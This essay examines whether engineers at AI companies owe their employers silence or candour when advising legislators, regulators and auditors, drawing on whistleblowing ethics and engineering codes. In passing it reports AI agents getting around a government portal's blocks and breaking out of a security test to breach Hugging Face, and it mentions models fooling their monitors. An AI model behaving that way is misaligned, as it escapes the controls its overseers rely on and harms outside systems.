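# Employer loyalty and honest input to AI policy by engineers at AI companies

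## Why governments depend on engineers who work for AI companies

Engineers and researchers at AI companies help make the rules for their own industry. They testify to legislatures, sit on standards committees, answer auditors' questions and occasionally report their employers to the authorities. Officials want their help because these employees know things that nobody outside the company knows. But their employers have a stake in what the officials decide, and would sometimes prefer that nobody answer an official's question honestly.

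Suppose an aide to a state legislator is drafting a bill that would require companies to test each new AI model for dangerous abilities before their own staff may use it. The aide asks a safety engineer at one of the companies whether the rule is feasible. The company has already told the legislature that it is not, because the tests would take months and hold up research. The engineer runs those tests, and the last round took three weeks. A truthful answer would contradict the company's public position, but if the engineer avoids the question, the aide will draft the bill based on a false claim that the aide has almost no other way to check.

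The engineer is a practitioner, meaning someone who builds, tests or secures AI systems for an employer. Drafting the bill is a governance process, which means any procedure that sets or enforces rules for AI: lawmaking, consultation, standard-setting, investigation or audit.

### What insiders know

In September 2024 the governor of California asked three scholars for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written in response, says that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have "the most holistic information" about what those models can do and what risks they carry. It advises officials to "trust but verify" by drawing on the developers' expertise and having somebody else check their claims.

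Outsiders know least about models that a company has not released. Customers complain about public models and researchers probe them, but only staff use internal models, so outsiders get no such evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist or what they do. These models can also be riskier to run than public ones, because staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and some internal systems have permission to change experimental code or start training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to ask, including whether the models work without human direction for seconds or for days, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews,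 and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. An engineer on the right team could answer most of these questions from memory.

Companies do publish plenty of test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. Most reported evaluations of their models but gave little detail on method, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A high score means little if the model has already seen the questions, and only someone inside the company can tell whether it has. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall is weak evidence of growing secrecy, because some of it may come from new indicators and a different set of companies, but 40 is still a low score.

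Even less public information is available about safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

Incidents are another reason for this dependence. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, got around the blocks on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the first access. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay after its discovery to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI found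 no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Australian side had failings too, because nobody there had noticed the breach and staff checked the mailbox once a day. Whether the delay was reasonable or, as the Australian prime minister thinks, far too long, people at OpenAI knew about an intrusion into a government system for some weeks before the government did.

New laws only partly close the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models in internal use and require companies to report incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But Kwon and Casper read the two laws as calling for summaries of risk while leaving the underlying test data with the company and providing no independent way to verify the summaries. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site. A federal bill would let regulators demand code, data and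 the models themselves, but regulators would first have to know which company to ask, and they would see no sign of a system used only inside a company.

Outside investigators supply some of the information governments lack, but on terms that the company sets. After OpenAI models broke out of a security test in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let the evaluation organisation METR investigate. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that METR got six days on the premises and access to only one of several incidents. Kokotajlo is a critic who left OpenAI partly to speak more freely. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) complains more generally that developers still largely decide how to evaluate their models and what information reaches officials.

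Governments are therefore interested in what the companies' staff know. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that "often, the only people with the information and expertise" to identify a model's risks are the people who build it. In other industries, whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits uncover 16.5%, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). However, AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and fraud is an imperfect comparison because it breaks a known rule, while a danger from an AI model may be a matter of judgment.

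Governments' dependence on these engineers has limits. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that developers alone cannot fully understand their technology, and that thousands of outside testers will find flaws that a company's own staff miss. A single engineer sees only part of the company, so even a sincere and well-placed one can be wrong. Engineers' view of their own work may also be getting worse. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations of their own work.

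### Where practitioners enter, and in what role

| Governance process | Practitioner's role | What the process needs from the role |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing or inquiry | Witness | Answers on the record, sometimes under oath |
| Public consultation or open letter | Signatory | A stated view, with a name behind it |
| Advisory body or standards committee | Committee expert | Technical judgment on draft rules |
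| Investigation, evaluation or audit | Contact for the auditor | Documents, access and explanations |
| Report to a regulator or other authority | Whistleblower | Evidence of wrongdoing or serious danger |

The engineer who takes the aide's call is a witness without the formalities.

Lawmakers give special weight to what practitioners say. More than 1,200 AI company employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, Fortune (2026) reported. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) cited "serious warnings from the people building them" in announcing the US congressman's support. But companies often send people who do not build AI to speak for them. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous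 abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. By the council speaker's account in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026), all but Meta agreed to come only after the council threatened subpoenas. The engineers who spoke most freely had already left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

One exchange there shows how hard it can be to judge an insider's answer. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied, "I don't know", and added that a 1% chance and a 20% chance would be equally unacceptable. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called this "flippant at best". The answer may have been evasive, or it may have been exactly true, since no agreed method exists for producing such a number. A council member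 without technical staff has little basis for deciding which.

Talking to outside assessors also carries risks. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to a safety organisation.

### What an employer may fairly protect

Companies have good reasons for not wanting every engineer to answer every question, most obviously to protect trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, accept that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. Companies also have security reasons, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help an attacker evade the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model might use such an account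 the same way.

A company may also reasonably want a lawyer to review what an engineer plans to tell an official, because a careless remark can resurface in a lawsuit. The company needs one agreed position as well. If its policy team and an engineer give an official different answers, the official cannot tell which answer commits the company, and the engineer may not know about a cost or contract that explains the difference.

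An interest in avoiding regulation is different, though it is often described in the same terms. Charnock and colleagues separate the two when they discuss how companies use internal models. Revealing the details could expose a company's methods to competitors. It could also reveal that models work with little human oversight, which would attract scrutiny. To protect the methods, they propose publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors in confidence. They concede that no redaction will solve the problem of scrutiny, because the regulator may dislike what it learns.

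A rough test, then, is whether the company would be content for the regulator to have the information in confidence. If so, its worry was competitors or attackers. If not, it probably fears the regulator's reaction. The test is imperfect because government offices leak and even a confidential report can lead to lawsuits. But it does catch the most common confusion, which is to treat a company's opposition to the testing bill as a reason to keep the aide from learning how long the tests take. The company is free to oppose the bill, and may be right to.

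### Reporting, advising and arguing

Much of the trouble over employees who speak to governments comes from confusing three different acts. Reporting wrongdoing means disclosing that the employer has broken a rule, deceived someone or put people in serious danger. It is called whistleblowing when an insider makes such a report to someone who can act on it. Giving technical advice means telling an official what is possible, how long it takes and what it would miss, without accusing anyone. Arguing for a policy means saying what the law ought to be, which depends on values as well as facts.

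The engineer could give advice, report wrongdoing and advocate for a bill in one phone call. "The tests took three weeks" is advice. "We skipped them for the last model and told the public otherwise" is a report of wrongdoing. "Your boss should pass this bill" is advocacy. A report of wrongdoing needs evidence that an investigator can follow up, advice needs competence and an honest margin of error, and advocacy needs reasons. Engineers have no special authority on how much delay is worth how much safety. An employer that treats all three as disloyalty will punish harmless advice. Legislators also need to tell them apart, or they will mistake an engineer's preferences for findings. In his five minutes before the Senate, Kokotajlo made claims about incidents, forecast about a 50% chance that AI will carry out the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, and proposed cutting the share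 of computing power that the leading companies spend on AI research. A senator could accept his claims about incidents while doubting the forecast and rejecting the proposal.

Advice is hard to distinguish from a report when a danger breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal. Tech Policy Press raised the same problem about the Hugging Face breach, saying that an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body might have had no clear legal protection. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made that complaint in a 2024 open letter calling for a "right to warn".

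### Candid input

Candid input is the standard that fits all three acts. Information or advice is candid if it is true, includes every material fact the speaker may properly share, and states the speaker's interests. A fact is material if knowing it could change the listener's decision.

Honest input to policy requires more than true statements, as older industries showed. Bommasani and colleagues recount how, in 1954, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking while their privately funded research reinforced the link to disease. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Some of these companies' statements were false. But much of the deception came from calls for more research, which are seldom false but misled listeners because the companies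 withheld the findings needed to interpret them. The parallel with AI is limited because the tobacco companies were hiding an answer that AI developers do not have for many AI risks.

Silence misleads when the listener takes it for an answer. If the aide asks whether anyone objects to the company's estimate of "months" and the engineer says nothing, the aide will reasonably conclude that the estimate is sound. An omission is much less harmful when the speaker declares it. On 16 September 2026, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. None of them covered the Medicare breach, but the accompanying framework put cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", so a careful reader could work out that the list was incomplete.

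A statement of interests can be brief. Wan and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that Kevin Klyman had taken a job at Google in October 2025, that the scores were final before then, and that a colleague had independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Critics also have interests to declare. Kokotajlo began by naming a previous job at OpenAI, the reasons for leaving, and the nonprofit that came after.

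The engineer on the phone might candidly tell the aide that the last round of tests took weeks, not months, though a more capable model could take longer. Some details of the method are confidential, and the engineer might say that the aide should ask the company for them under a secrecy agreement. A candid answer might also disclose that the engineer owns shares in the company, is not speaking for it, and knows that it takes a different view, which the aide should hear from the people who hold it.

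## What loyalty to an employer can require

An engineer who tells the aide that the tests took three weeks weakens the employer's case against the bill, and some managers would call that disloyal. Philosophers have debated since the early 1980s whether employees owe their companies loyalty and when other duties outweigh it. Most of that debate concerns whistleblowing, so it needs adapting to a phone call that doesn't involve any wrongdoing.

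The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* defines loyalty, roughly, as a readiness to stand by a person or group that one values for its own sake, even if it requires some sacrifice. An engineer who guards a trade secret because of a signed agreement, but would leave tomorrow for better pay, is keeping a promise without being especially loyal. Loyalty matters when the contract doesn't apply, because it would be a reason to stay quiet about something the engineer is legally free to mention.

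### Loyalty to a company

Ronald Duska gave the most sceptical answer in 1985, arguing that a company is not a proper object of loyalty, so an employee who exposes it betrays nothing. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, finds two premises in the argument. The first is that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, such as families and friendships, and the second is that employment demands no such sacrifice. In a summary from the research database EBSCO, Duska's conclusion is that employers have no right to demand loyalty from their staff. Whistleblowers still face a conflict on this view, but a textbook summary from Oxford University Press describes it as one between what they owe society and what they owe themselves, since they can expect reprisals.

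Corvino calls the argument unsound, and both premises look weak. Soldiers are loyal to armies that pay them, and some employees turn down better offers to help a struggling company survive. But refuting Duska does not show why employees would owe loyalty. Even if Duska is right, the engineer still has obligations under the contract and to colleagues, who may well have made unrewarded sacrifices for one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an outside investigation can hurt many people in an organisation who did nothing wrong.

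Marcia Baron's *The Moral Status of Loyalty* (1984), a monograph written for engineers, argues that loyalty is worth having because it sustains relationships, but dangerous because a loyal person favours someone without asking whether the favour is fair. Baron therefore holds that loyalty should play no part where a role calls for impartial judgment, and that the duty not to harm the public outranks it. She also holds that people are loyal to other people and groups, and prefers the word "commitment" for attachment to a cause. In Baron's terms, an engineer who joined an AI company to make AI safe has a commitment to a cause. The company cannot claim that commitment as loyalty to itself, and if the company drifts from the cause, the commitment gives the engineer a reason to speak.

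Sissela Bok also gives loyalty limited weight. In a 1980 essay on whistleblowing and professional responsibility, she identified three elements of whistleblowing, each with its own obligation. Because whistleblowers dissent, they must take care to be accurate. Because they breach loyalty, they must try internal routes first, unless there is no time or the wrongdoers control those routes. Because they accuse particular people, they must treat those people fairly, which includes giving them a chance to answer.

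Robert Larmer argues that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer, because loyalty means acting in the employer's real interests and wrongdoing does not serve them. This is plausible for a company that is hiding a defect, since the defect will probably come out anyway. The argument applies less well to the aide's call, because the company may really be better off if the bill fails, and a truthful answer would then harm its interests.

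Loyalty to an employer is a form of partiality, which William Godwin challenged in the 1790s by asking what magic there is in the pronoun "my" that could overturn impartial truth. One reply, from the philosopher R. M. Hare, is that partiality often serves everybody, because children would fare worse if mothers cared equally for every child in the world. Similarly, research teams could hardly work if every member took every disagreement to a newspaper. But this argument defends loyalty only when it does the public some good, and hiding dangers from the public does none. Ewin argues in *Corporate Loyalty* that managers should therefore not simply seek whatever loyalty they can get.

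The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes forfeited loyalty from overridden loyalty. A company forfeits loyalty when it no longer deserves any, for instance by deceiving its own staff about a danger. A stronger duty can also override loyalty that the company still deserves. In that case, an engineer still owes it to the company to give advance notice, disclose no more than necessary and leave uninvolved colleagues out of it. The encyclopedia calls this loyal opposition, which is close to what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice".

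### De George's conditions

Most later writers start from a set of conditions that the business ethicist Richard De George proposed, and which TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* restates. De George held that an employee may go public when all of the following are true:

- The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
- The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
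- The employee has exhausted the other internal procedures, or has used as many as the danger makes reasonable.

Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice.

The conditions that make whistleblowing permissible protect the company from needless damage. The further conditions that make it a duty mostly protect the employee, since De George did not think morality could require people to ruin their careers for a merely symbolic act. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether the personal risks, including dismissal and prison, put whistleblowing beyond the call of duty. De George thought they usually do, but not always.

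De George developed this view partly through the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. He argued that Ford's engineers had to tell managers about the danger but had no general duty to insist that managers adopt the engineers' standard of safety. In his view, how much safety to buy, and at what price, is not an engineering question. AI companies could make a similar argument to a safety engineer who loses a dispute about a release.

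### Davis and complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis (1996) objects that De George's theory does not fit actual whistleblowers in three respects. De George presents the duty as one of preventing harm at a reasonable personal sacrifice, yet whistleblowers usually suffer greatly (the paradox of burden). Many of them expose wrongs that threaten no serious injury, or whose damage is already done (the paradox of missing harm). They also seldom prevent the harm they warn about, or have much reason to expect that they will (the paradox of failure).

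Davis tests both theories on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, Boisjoly argued against launching in cold weather. Thiokol at first advised against the launch, then withdrew the advice, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly later testified to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. Almost everyone regards that testimony as a model of whistleblowing, but it came too late to save the crew. A theory based on preventing harm therefore has trouble explaining why he had to give it.

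Davis's alternative starts from the fact that most whistleblowers are deeply involved in what they reveal. In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, Davis derives the obligation from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On this account, employees must speak if their information comes from their work for a legitimate organisation they joined voluntarily, and if they believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal it. Both beliefs must be justified and true. Davis does not require a good chance of success or proof that would convince an outsider. On Davis's reading, Boisjoly meets these conditions because Thiokol was giving the commission a misleading account of the launch, and Boisjoly's engineering work would have supported that account if Boisjoly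 had kept quiet.

Defenders of De George reply that the paradoxes rest on misreadings, and they have a point about failure. De George describes when people ought to blow the whistle, so if whistleblowers usually fail, it may only follow that few of them had a duty to do it and that many did more than they had to. Davis's complicity theory has a limit too. As CIO Wiki notes, it covers only current insiders, so it doesn't apply to researchers who speak after they leave, as some of the best-known critics of AI companies did. But it does explain well why an engineer who ran the tests has a stronger reason to speak about them than a colleague who only heard about them.

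### Whistleblowing as part of the job

De George and Davis both picture a lone employee who defies their organisation. Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think this picture obscures how whistleblowing can be a duty. Their *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* argues that whistleblowing is a duty as an institutional practice, one of the ordinary ways members of an organisation answer to each other for how they use their positions, but that as an individual act of dissent it can be praiseworthy without being a duty. Their *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019) contrasts views of whistleblowing as a last resort with views of it as a duty and suggests using them together, since the same practice can be an extraordinary act of conscience in one setting and routine self-correction in another.

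Jing (2023) argues in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that an organisation is a system of connected roles, which works only if people perform those roles properly. One person's wrongdoing therefore threatens everybody's work, and reporting it helps keep the organisation working. Such reporting is part of an internal investigator's job. A safety engineer at an AI company is in a similar position, because the company hired them to find and point out dangers.

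Jing objects that the theory assumes a transparent and well-run organisation in which wrongdoing is an occasional lapse. Where secrecy is the norm or wrongdoing is systematic, nobody listens to concerns raised through the channel. *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) also criticises the theory, arguing that disclosure should stay a last resort and that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist an unjust practice. A junior engineer and a chief scientist who know the same fact may bear very different responsibility for it.

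The duty may also reach beyond the organisation. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2022), in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media*, argue that every member of a well-ordered society has a general duty to help correct institutional failures, and that journalists just happen to be well placed to carry it out. By that reasoning, an AI engineer who sees a public body failing, for example by preparing to base a rule on a false premise, has some duty to help as a citizen as well as an employee. But their examples come from politics, and a legislature that lacks information has not obviously failed in their sense.

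### A lawful release that one engineer thinks is dangerous

Suppose a company is about to release a model. The release is legal, the tests followed company policy, and the review board has approved it. One engineer on the test team thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that the model will help somebody start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Four colleagues have studied the same results and put the chance at 1 in 100,000. The engineer has raised the objection with the manager and then with the board, which listened carefully and sided with the four colleagues.

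Read literally, De George's conditions do not even permit this engineer to go public. De George asks whether the product will do serious harm, and by the engineer's own estimate it almost certainly will not. The engineer also lacks evidence that would convince an impartial observer. Four informed people have seen the evidence and remain unconvinced, although they are hardly impartial if they own shares in the company. Because the release breaks no law, a regulator who learned of it might be unable to act.

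A defender of De George would probably begin by replacing "will do serious harm" with expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The engineer's estimate implies 200 expected deaths, and the colleagues' estimate implies one. The answer then depends heavily on how far the engineer should defer to the others. If all five estimates count equally, their ordinary average is about 1 in 2,450, or 41 expected deaths, but one high estimate can dominate an ordinary average. Their geometric average, the fifth root of their product, is about 1 in 35,000, or three expected deaths. De George's conditions don't specify which average to use.

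Expected harm is also an easy test to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can pass it. Even if twenty engineers were all sincere and each could go public alone, the one who did so would tend to be the one who had overestimated the danger most. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Changing the audience works better than adjusting the arithmetic. The case for strict conditions is that going public can badly damage a company that has done nothing wrong. A confidential report to a regulator with technical staff does much less damage if the engineer is mistaken, so it should require less proof. Evidence that the risk deserves an independent look would be enough, and the engineer can provide it by documenting the test results, the size of the disagreement and the absence of any outside review. *A justification of whistleblowing* (2017) lends some support to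 this, since it makes the case for disclosure depend on proper intent and on being informative and truthful about a matter of public interest.

We can loosen De George's demand for a probable effect in the same way. Suppose a confidential report has a 5% chance of prompting a delay that removes the danger. The report then saves about two lives in expectation. Saving two lives may well justify an awkward month at work, but it is much less clear that it obliges someone to lose a career. With this change, it is therefore easier to show that the report is permissible than that it is obligatory.

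Davis's account does not require impartial proof or a likely effect, but it does require the engineer to believe, correctly, that the company is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing. The difficulty is that if the four colleagues are right about the risk, there is no wrong and hence no duty, and the engineer cannot use the theory to find out who is right. Waiting for the outcome would not settle it either, since a reckless release may harm nobody and a justifiable one may still do harm. TU Delft's *The challenger launch decision* points out that no space flight is completely safe, so the decision to launch the shuttle could have been justifiable and the accident bad luck.

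A defender of Davis could argue that the wrong lies in how the company describes the release. If the company announces that its experts found no significant risk when they were in fact divided, it misrepresents them, and the engineer's own tests help make the announcement credible. The engineer then has a duty to correct the statement, whatever the true risk. If the company reports the disagreement, the engineer has no such duty, even if the engineer is right about the danger. This would be an odd result for a theory meant to prevent epidemics, but Davis's theory is meant to keep people from taking part in others' wrongs.

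Bok reserves whistleblowing for present or imminent threats for which the whistleblower can hold particular people responsible. Minnesota State's textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* also lists imminence among its criteria for breaking a confidence. A small chance of an epidemic at some unknown date is not imminent, but the model's release is, and it may be the last point at which anyone can prevent the harm. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. So it seems reasonable to measure imminence by the last chance to act rather than by the date of the damage.

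For Ceva and Bocchiola, there may be nothing to correct, since everyone did their job and the procedure ran as designed. They would still expect the board to give the engineer its reasons and the engineer to put the objection on record. Their account better supports an outside report if the procedure was defective, for example because every board member stood to gain from an early release. Duska's argument removes one obstacle to speaking but doesn't give the engineer a reason to speak.

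The engineer has a reasonable case for making a confidential report but a weak one for giving a newspaper interview. On these facts the company acted in good faith, so the engineer still owes it loyalty. Even if the possible harm outweighs that loyalty, the loyalty is another reason to choose the option that damages the company less.

### Advice when nobody has done wrong

The aide's question about test times is a milder case, provided that the company believed its own estimate of "months". The requirement to exhaust internal procedures was meant to let the company put things right before anyone accused it, so it serves no purpose when nobody has any wrongdoing to confess. Loyalty may still make the engineer reluctant to speak openly. How far the engineer may act on that reluctance depends on what form the reticence takes.

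If the aide never mentions test times and the engineer doesn't bring them up, the engineer is declining to volunteer information. If the aide asks and the engineer says, "I can't discuss that, you would have to ask the company", the engineer is declining to answer. Misleading the aide means causing them to believe something false. The engineer can do that without making a false statement, or even by staying silent, if the aide takes the silence for an answer. For example, "A full round of tests can take months" might be true of some future model, but the aide will take it as a description of the present one.

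Loyalty to an employer, the argument goes, can justify declining to volunteer information or to answer a question, but not misleading someone. Loyalty is a special duty to particular people, and it can properly govern how engineers use what is theirs to give or withhold, such as time, effort and opinions. The aide has no general claim to everything the engineer knows, but does have the claim everyone has not to be deceived, and neither the engineer nor the company can waive that claim for the aide. Engineering codes describe the engineer as the employer's faithful agent, but an employer cannot give an agent a permission it does not have. A refusal also lets the aide know that something is missing and ask elsewhere, whereas an aide who has been misled stops looking.

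A company might answer that lobbying is like a trial, where lawyers may present only one side. But lawyers may not deceive the court, and trials work because the other side can examine the evidence, which it often can't do in AI policy. The analogy does give a company's lobbyist some room for selective argument, because officials know that lobbyists represent the company. An engineer has less room when an official asks for a fact, because the official is relying on the answer to be complete.

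A more serious objection is that the engineer's silence may leave the aide believing the company's "months", just as a lie would. On this view, the distinction between silence and lying mainly protects the engineer's conscience. It also suits companies, because an employer that controls all the evidence can get most of what it wants from silence alone. The argument that refusing to answer sends people to other sources fails when there are no other sources.

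The objection is right about some silences. When an engineer knows that the employer's statement is false, did the work that disproves it, and is talking to someone who has no other way to check it, saying nothing comes close to taking part in the error. Davis's idea of complicity explains why. The original error was innocent, but it is no longer entirely so once the engineer knows about it and lets the company go on using it. In that situation, loyalty can at most justify withholding the details. The engineer should still tell the aide not to treat the company's figure as settled, and tell the company that the figure is wrong.

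But the objection does not show that silence is always as bad as lying. An engineer who had to volunteer every useful fact to every official could keep no confidences and would have little time for anything else, whereas people can always meet a duty not to mislead anyone. Most of what engineers know is also less decisive than a three-week test, because it is partial, other people know it too, or an official could get it by asking the company.

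Selective refusals can also mislead. An engineer who answers when the facts help the company and pleads confidentiality when they do not may leave the aide with a badly skewed picture without saying anything false. To avoid this, the engineer can decide which subjects are off limits before considering which side the answers favour. If test times are confidential, they should stay confidential even in years when testing really does take months and saying so would help the company.

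## What professional codes of ethics say

Professional societies have tried to settle what engineers owe their employers and what they owe everyone else. Four of their codes could apply to an engineer at an AI company. The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM, 2018) is for everyone who works in computing, including students. IEEE, the world's largest organisation of technical professionals, has a shorter code for engineers of many kinds. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also wrote a joint code for software engineers, and IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* still gives the 1999 text. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a code for licensed engineers, such as those who design bridges and water systems.

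All four codes are older than ChatGPT. NSPE last revised its code in July 2019, and Idaho State University dates IEEE's latest revision to June 2020. Only two of the four codes mention AI. ACM asks for "extraordinary care" in identifying the risks of machine learning systems, and IEEE asks members to help the public understand "intelligent systems".

| Duty | ACM | IEEE | Software Engineering Code | NSPE |
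|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Treat the public good as the primary consideration (preamble); avoid harm (1.2) | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount (I.1) | Act consistently with the public interest (1); approve software only on a well-founded belief that it is safe (1.03) | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount (II.1) |
| Duty to the employer | Follow its rules unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to (2.3) | No clause | Serve its best interests, consistent with the public interest (2) | Act as its faithful agent or trustee (II.4) |
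| Confidentiality | Keep confidences, but evidence of a breach of law, of an organisation's rules or of the code may go to appropriate authorities (1.7) | No clause on business secrets | Keep confidences where the law and the public interest allow (2.05) | Reveal nothing without consent unless the law or the code authorises or requires it (II.1.c; see also III.4) |
| Reporting danger | Report signs of risk; if leaders do not act, whistleblowing may be necessary (1.2) | Promptly disclose whatever might endanger the public or the environment (I.1) | Disclose actual or potential danger to appropriate persons or authorities (1.04) | When overruled in a way that endangers life or property, notify the employer and any other appropriate authority (II.1.a) |
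| Honesty in public statements | Make no deliberately false or misleading claims (1.3); give objective, credible testimony (2.5) | State claims and estimates honestly and realistically (I.5) | Avoid deception in all statements (1.06) and misleading claims about software (6.07) | Include all relevant information (II.3.a); name interested parties (II.3.c); omit no material fact (III.3.a) |
| Conflicts of interest | Be forthright about real or perceived conflicts (1.3) | Avoid them where possible and disclose the rest (I.3) | Disclose unavoidable conflicts (4.05); join no body in which one's own or one's employer's conflicts are undisclosed (4.06) | Disclose all known or potential conflicts (II.4.a) |

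The IEEE code never mentions employers' interests, so it gives no support to an engineer who wants to stay quiet out of loyalty. The NSPE code makes the strongest demand, requiring engineers to serve each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees". In *Sustainable Development*, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which interprets the code, explains that engineers learn a great deal about a client's affairs and could do the client real damage by revealing it. But a faithful agent also has to deliver bad news. Clause III.1.b requires engineers to warn an employer when they believe a project will fail. By the same logic, the engineer who tells the policy team that its figure of "months" is wrong is serving the company, even if the message is unwelcome.

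NSPE also has the most useful clause for anyone who talks to lawmakers. Under II.3.c, engineers may make no technical statement that interested parties have "inspired or paid for" unless they first name those parties and reveal any interest of their own. The word "inspired" covers salaried engineers who speak at the policy team's request without a separate fee. They would have to begin by saying, for example, that the company asked for the statement and that they own shares in it. Many committees also have their own disclosure rules. ACM tells members not to speak for an organisation without its authorisation, so engineers who speak only for themselves should say so. Together, II.3.c and II.3.a, which requires engineers to include all relevant information, come close to defining candid input.

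### Which duty comes first

All four codes put the public first, but they differ on how much has to be at stake before an engineer may break a confidence.

Under NSPE's code, public safety overrides an engineer's duty of confidentiality when people are in danger. In Case 89-7, the owner of an apartment building told a structural engineer in confidence about electrical and mechanical faults that violated building codes. The Board found that the engineer acted unethically by keeping quiet. It called confidentiality a significant obligation but held, in a passage quoted in a later NSPE opinion, that "matters of public health and safety must take precedence". When nobody is in danger, the employer's claim to loyalty usually prevails. According to TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict*, the Board reads the code as requiring a report to the authorities only when the public is at risk.

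ACM's exception is wider in one respect, because it covers evidence of violations of the ACM code itself, including deliberately misleading claims, which the code prohibits. The Software Engineering Code has the widest exception, since it protects a confidence only where secrecy is consistent with the public interest. However, clause 2.09 also prohibits engineers from promoting interests adverse to their employer unless a higher ethical concern is at stake.

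The codes would therefore give different advice to the engineer whose last round of tests took three weeks. Suppose test times are confidential and the company honestly believes its estimate of "months". Under the NSPE code, the engineer should decline to give the figure, since a wrong estimate in a debate about a bill does not by itself endanger anyone. ACM's exception does not apply either, because an honest mistake is not a violation. If the company knows the estimate is wrong, however, the test log is evidence of dishonest conduct, and the ACM code would let the engineer show it to an appropriate authority. Under the Software Engineering Code, the engineer could argue in both cases that legislators need accurate figures to write a safety law. None of the codes would let the engineer endorse the company's estimate.

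The ACM Code and the Software Engineering Code both state that they are not algorithms for making ethical decisions. ACM asks readers to weigh the principles together. The Software Engineering Code suggests asking, among other questions, how a reasonably well-informed public would view the decision. That question is helpful for someone whose colleagues all work for the same company.

ACM also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful" and tells members to assess a situation carefully before they report. This is sound advice for the engineer in the earlier example whose four colleagues thought an epidemic far less likely. A false alarm can delay a useful product, damage colleagues' reputations and make officials less willing to listen next time. ACM places whistleblowing after leaders have failed to act, an order that resembles De George's conditions. IEEE,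 by contrast, asks for prompt disclosure of anything that "might endanger the public", which describes much of what a safety team finds. Read literally, the IEEE clause would require such a team to make frequent disclosures. It is workable only if the first disclosure can go to a manager, which the wording permits because it doesn't specify a recipient.

### How NSPE's Board has ruled

The Board applies these clauses to real and hypothetical cases. It offers its opinions as guidance, not as legal advice.

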